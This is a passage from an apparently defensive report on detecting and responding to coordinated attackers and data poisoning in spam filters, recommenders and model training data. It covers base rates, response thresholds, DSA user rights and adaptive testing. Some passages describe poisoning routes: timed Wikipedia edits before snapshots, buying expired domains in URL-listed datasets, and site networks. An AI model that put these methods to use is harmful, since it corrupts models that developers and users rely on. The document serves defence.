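Suppose a site has a million users and 0.5% of them, or 5,000, are attackers. A detector catches 90% of the attackers and wrongly flags 1% of honest users. It flags 4,500 attackers and 9,950 honest users, so only 31% of the 14,450 flags are right. Most flags are wrong despite the low error rate because honest users outnumber attackers 199 to 1.

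The same detector gives very different results on sites with more or fewer attackers:

| Attackers among a million users | Attackers flagged | Honest users flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 45,000 | 9,500 | 83% |
| 0.5% | 4,500 | 9,950 | 31% |
| 0.05% | 450 | 9,995 | 4% |

An operator rarely knows the true share of attackers, but can estimate how many flags are right by investigating a random sample of flagged accounts. For 90% of the flags to be right when 0.5% of users are attackers, the detector could flag at most 500 honest people. This is a false positive rate of 0.05%, a twentieth of the rate in the example.

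A second detector can help. If it has the same error rates as the first and its mistakes are independent, both detectors flag 4,050 attackers and about 100 honest people, so 98% of the remaining flags are right. But two detectors that both look for unusual agreement will tend to make the same mistakes. If 2,000 of the 9,950 honest suspects are watch collectors whom both detectors flag, about 2,080 honest people remain on the list and only 66% of the flags are right.

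### How sure the operator has to be

Whether 31% is enough depends on what the operator does next. Let *p* be the probability that a flagged user is an attacker, *B* the damage that a response prevents if the user is one, and *C* the harm that it does if the user is honest. On average, the response gains *pB* and costs (1 − *p*)*C*. It is worthwhile when *pB* is larger, which means when

*p* > *C*/(*B* + *C*).

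Suppose that banning an attacker prevents 10 units of damage and banning an honest user does 50 units of harm. A ban is then worthwhile only if the probability that the user is an attacker is above 50/60, or 83%. Silently reducing a user's weight might prevent only 8 units of damage from an attacker, since some of the attack still gets through, but do 1 unit of harm to an honest user. The threshold for reducing the weight is 1/9, or 11%.

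With 31% of flags right, banning all 14,450 suspects would prevent 45,000 units of damage and do 497,500 units of harm. Reducing the suspects' weight would prevent 36,000 units of damage and do 9,950 units of harm. Having this milder option also means the operator needs to be more certain before banning a user, because a ban now has to do better than down-weighting rather than better than doing nothing. Compared with down-weighting, a ban prevents 2 more units of damage if the user is an attacker and does 49 more units of harm if the user is honest, so the operator should prefer a ban only if the probability that the user is an attacker is above 49/51, or about 96%.

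These figures are invented, and real ones are hard to estimate. Down-weighting also doesn't harm everyone equally. One watch collector whose votes lose most of their weight hardly notices, but if the detector flags nearly all the collectors, the filter stops learning what any of them want. Operators may underestimate this harm because people who don't know their votes count for less can't complain about it.

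When a single successful attack would do great damage, even a weak suspicion can justify a mild response. If holding back a harmless batch of mail loses 1 unit of value, and holding back a malicious one saves an order worth 500, then holding back a suspicious batch is justified when the probability of an attack is above 1/501, or about 0.2%.

### What attackers learn from each response

An operator also has to consider what a response reveals, because attackers change their methods once they know what gave them away.

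| Response | Cost to an honest user | What an attacker can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Down-weighting | Less influence, usually without knowing it | Little, unless the attacker can see whether a vote still moves a score |
| Quarantine before training | Their input counts later | Little until the attack fails to have an effect |
| Check items | A few extra questions | That the operator is testing, if the items are recognisable |
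| Human review | None, unless the reviewer is wrong | Nothing, unless the reviewer contacts the account |
| Suspension | Loss of the account | Which accounts the operator caught, and when |
| Rollback | Loss of recent improvements | That the operator noticed the damage, but not which accounts it suspects |

Suspending accounts reveals the most to an attacker about how they were detected. If an attacker runs 50 accounts and the operator suspends only the 30 that voted within the same minute, the attacker will vary the timing of the next campaign. Bursztein advises operators to give attackers as little feedback as possible, for example by not returning detailed error codes or confidence values, and to delay the feedback they do give. An operator can do this by reducing the weight of the accounts' votes at once and suspending the accounts weeks later, when the attacker can no longer easily tell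 which vote led to the suspension.

Review is the usual way to firm up a 31% suspicion, but at five minutes per account, 14,450 reviews take about 1,200 hours. Check items take less time and can shorten the list, though an attacker with one narrow aim will answer most of them correctly. Reviewers should therefore start with the cases where a mistake in either direction would do the most harm.

*Quarantine* means holding input back until the operator has tested it. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) recommends keeping outside data on isolated systems and running automated tests for poisoning before using it. The Centre, which issued this guidance with agencies from seven other countries and updated it in March 2026, considers prevention often more effective than detection for such risks. Waiting also gives patterns time to emerge, such as 50 accounts that slowly converge on the same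 advert. However, holding every report for a week would make a spam filter a week late in recognising each new spam campaign, so it makes sense to delay only suspicious reports.

Delay is more practical for web text, where attackers can exploit the moment of collection. *AI Data Security* (2025), by the US National Security Agency and American, British, Australian and New Zealand partners, gives the example of Wikipedia, which releases copies of its pages twice a month at known times. An attacker can edit a page just before it is copied, leaving volunteers too little time to undo the change. The guidance cites an analysis in which attackers could poison up to 6.5% of Wikipedia this way. It recommends copying pages in a random order, or freezing edits long enough for someone to review them.

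Another risk comes from datasets that list web addresses instead of storing the pages. Anyone who buys an expired address can change what developers download, and in one case enough addresses for an effective attack cost only $60. To prevent this, whoever compiles the list can store a *hash* of each file, a short code that changes if the file does, and developers can discard any file whose code no longer matches. This works without identifying the attacker, but it doesn't help if the file was already false when it was listed.

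For uncurated pages, NSA suggests relying on consensus, such as trusting an image's caption only if the same image and caption appear together on many websites. This stops an attack that uses a single site, but not one that uses a network of sites like Pravda.

Rolling back to an earlier version of the model, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, works even if the operator never finds out who caused the damage. The operator must have a version from before the attack, and the Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends keeping a registry of versions that the organisation has tested and approved. The operator must also remove the bad input, or the next training run will teach the model the same thing again. The NSA recommends recording every change to the training data, which helps the operator find that input.

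### Safeguards from Google's practice

Most of these responses begin with a suspicion, but after describing the attacks on Gmail, Bursztein recommends four safeguards that an operator can keep in place all the time.

**No small group of users or network addresses should supply a large part of the training data.** The operator can cap the number of examples per user or give each further example less weight. For instance, if a user's first report counts fully, the second counts half, the third a third and so on, 1,000 reports from one account count as about 7.5 full reports, and an ordinary user's five count as about 2.3. But an attacker who spreads the 1,000 reports over 1,000 accounts keeps their full weight. Bursztein notes that widespread limits on accounts and addresses are a major reason for the busy black market in both.

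**The operator can compare the new model with the old one on the same traffic.** In a "dark launch", the new filter processes real mail alongside the old one, but only the old one's decisions take effect. The operator can also try the new filter on a fraction of users or on past mail. The two filters might disagree on only 10,000 of ten million messages (0.1%), but if 6,000 of those are watch adverts, the operator should find out why before launching the new filter.

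NSA also advises considering the speed of a change. Abrupt and dramatic changes are more likely to come from an attacker, while slow ones are more likely to be *data drift*, the ordinary change in a system's input over time. This is only a rule of thumb, because honest customers can react abruptly, as United's did in April 2017, and a patient attacker can move slowly. If an attack shifts a filter's verdicts on watch adverts by one percentage point a week, no weekly comparison looks alarming, but after 20 weeks the shift is 20 points. Also comparing the new model with one from several months ago would reveal the shift.

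Before launching a new model, the operator can test it on a "golden" set of known attacks and normal content whose correct classification is certain, and launch it only if it classifies the set accurately. The operator should measure accuracy separately for each type of content. If 20 of 2,000 test messages are watch adverts and the new filter misclassifies them all, overall accuracy falls by only one percentage point. The operator also needs to protect the test set because, as the Australian Cyber Security Centre warns, any comparison with it is invalid if an attacker has poisoned it. Like any general sample, the set can also miss an attack aimed at one future email.

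Linking feedback directly to punishment is risky. If a filter blocks any sender reported by 50 accounts, a shopkeeper with 50 accounts can get a rival's mail blocked. Bursztein recommends assessing whether the feedback is authentic, then combining it with other evidence. He also warns against assuming that whoever benefits from an attack is behind it. Google has seen many cases of attackers buying fake engagement for other people's legitimate content, to cover their tracks or to get innocent users punished.

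Bursztein gives no figures for how much these safeguards reduce successful attacks. Still, the second and third can also catch damage from honest mistakes.

NSA similarly advises operators to test a model again whenever they add new data or user feedback, and to protect that feedback as carefully as the original training data. It also suggests that, if there are few poisoned examples, operators add enough clean ones to outnumber them. This suggestion is weaker, because the amount of clean data made little difference in the experiments by Souly and colleagues. Clean data is more likely to help if it covers the same subject as the attack.

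### Secrecy, reasons and complaints

Safeguards of this kind work even if attackers know about them, but many detectors depend partly on secrecy. If a shop announced that it investigates accounts with ten or more rated items in common, attackers would keep the overlap to nine or fewer. Bursztein lists the main parts of Gmail's defences but leaves out "a few other secret techniques". Gmail combines several kinds of detector partly so that a spammer has to get past all of them.

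Attackers can work out a secret rule by experiment, so secrecy only delays them. It also hurts honest people, because a user who doesn't know why a site suspended her can't show that the reason was wrong, and outside researchers can't check whether the rule mostly affects one group.

The EU's Digital Services Act, in the text that the Council of the European Union (2022) published for adoption, requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess their systemic risks every year, including how "intentional manipulation" through inauthentic or automated use affects those risks. The platforms must then take reasonable and proportionate measures, while paying particular attention to the effects on fundamental rights.

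The Act also gives users rights when a platform acts against them for posting something illegal or against its rules:

- The platform must give a clear and specific reason for removing or demoting their content or suspending their account. It must state the facts it relied on and whether it used automated means.
- Users have at least six months to complain free of charge. Qualified staff must supervise the decision, and the platform may not leave it to software alone.
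- Users can take the dispute to a certified outside body, whose decision is not binding, or to court.

The duty to give reasons doesn't apply to deceptive high-volume commercial content, so a platform need not tell a spammer which signs revealed the campaign. It does apply to a political campaign that breaks the rules, and the organiser could learn a good deal from 50 statements of reasons. The complaint rules exempt most small companies.

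These rights fit suspension better than down-weighting. A platform that demotes a review must give the author a reason, but the wording about "visibility" doesn't clearly cover leaving the review in place and counting it less in the score, or dropping a thumbs-up from a training set. So down-weighting, the response that requires the least certainty, is also the one users are least likely to discover or be able to challenge. An operator could reduce this problem by telling users in general terms that not every vote counts equally, and by regularly reviewing a random sample of down-weighted accounts.

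The Act has a separate rule for people who frequently submit clearly unfounded reports of illegal content. The platform must warn them and then stop processing their reports for a reasonable time. It has to consider the number of unfounded reports and their share of the total. Twenty unfounded reports suggest abuse if the person submitted only 20, but a busy volunteer might submit that many among 1,000. The platform must also consider the gravity of the misuse and, "where it is possible to identify it", the person's intention.

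Independent auditors can check secret methods without publishing them. The largest platforms must pay for an audit every year and give the auditors access to all relevant data, while the auditors keep confidential information out of the public version. Outsiders still find it hard to judge whether the platforms' measures work. *From First to Second Iteration*, a review of platforms' risk reports by the European civil-society groups Liberties and EPD, calls for independent verification of whether they do. *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures* (2026) criticises the EU regulators' first annual overview of these risks as largely a descriptive compilation.

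Regulators have begun to enforce the duty on manipulation. After Romania's constitutional court annulled an election, the European Commission opened proceedings against the video platform TikTok. According to the digital rights group EFF, the proceedings partly concern the risk of "coordinated inauthentic manipulation" of TikTok's recommender.

### Testing against attackers who adapt

Published tests tend to overstate how well a detector works, partly because attackers make up a larger share of users in the tests than on real sites. In a test with 1,000 attackers and 1,000 honest users, the detector from the start of this section flags 900 attackers and ten honest users, so 99% of its flags are correct. On the site where 0.5% of users are attackers, 31% of its flags are correct.

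Unlike real attackers, simulated ones also usually don't change their attack and try again. Suppose each new variant of an attack has an independent 10% chance of getting past the detector. An attacker who can test 20 variants has an 88% chance of finding at least one that works, and can then use it for the whole campaign. The detector still catches 90% of random variants, but it may catch almost none of the accounts in the campaign. With only five tries, the attacker's chance falls to 41%, which is why Bursztein also recommends limiting how often anyone can test a system.

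Using real attacks avoids this problem but creates another, because the operator knows only about the attackers it has already caught. Suppose a site has 5,000 attackers, and an old detector found 3,000 of them. A new detector finds 2,850 of those and 200 of the other 2,000. The test shows a catch rate of 95%, when the true rate is 61%, and it counts the 200 new attackers as false positives.

Researchers can correct for much of this. They should let the simulated attacker know how the detector works and adapt to it, within a stated budget of accounts, money and attempts. Ideally, a separate team plays the attacker, since the detector's builders may not try hard to break it. The team should also report how much damage the adapted attack still does, because disguise often weakens an attack.

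The simulated attackers shouldn't be too well organised, either. De Toni and colleagues assume only that participants share a target and an action, such as flagging the same videos, without coordinating in real time. They point out that large campaigns have grown from public appeals with little central direction. A detector that looks for simultaneous clicks may do well against a script but miss such a campaign. They describe their study as an audit before deployment, and argue that operators should run such tests before using a system like theirs widely.

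The honest users in the test matter as much as the attackers. They should include people who are easy to mistake for attackers, such as fans, protesters and customers with a shared grievance, and the results should show the false positive rate for each group. The test also needs enough honest users to measure a low false positive rate. If a detector flags none of 200 honest users, its true false positive rate could still be as high as about 1.5%, which on a site with a million users would mean wrongly flagging nearly 15,000 people.
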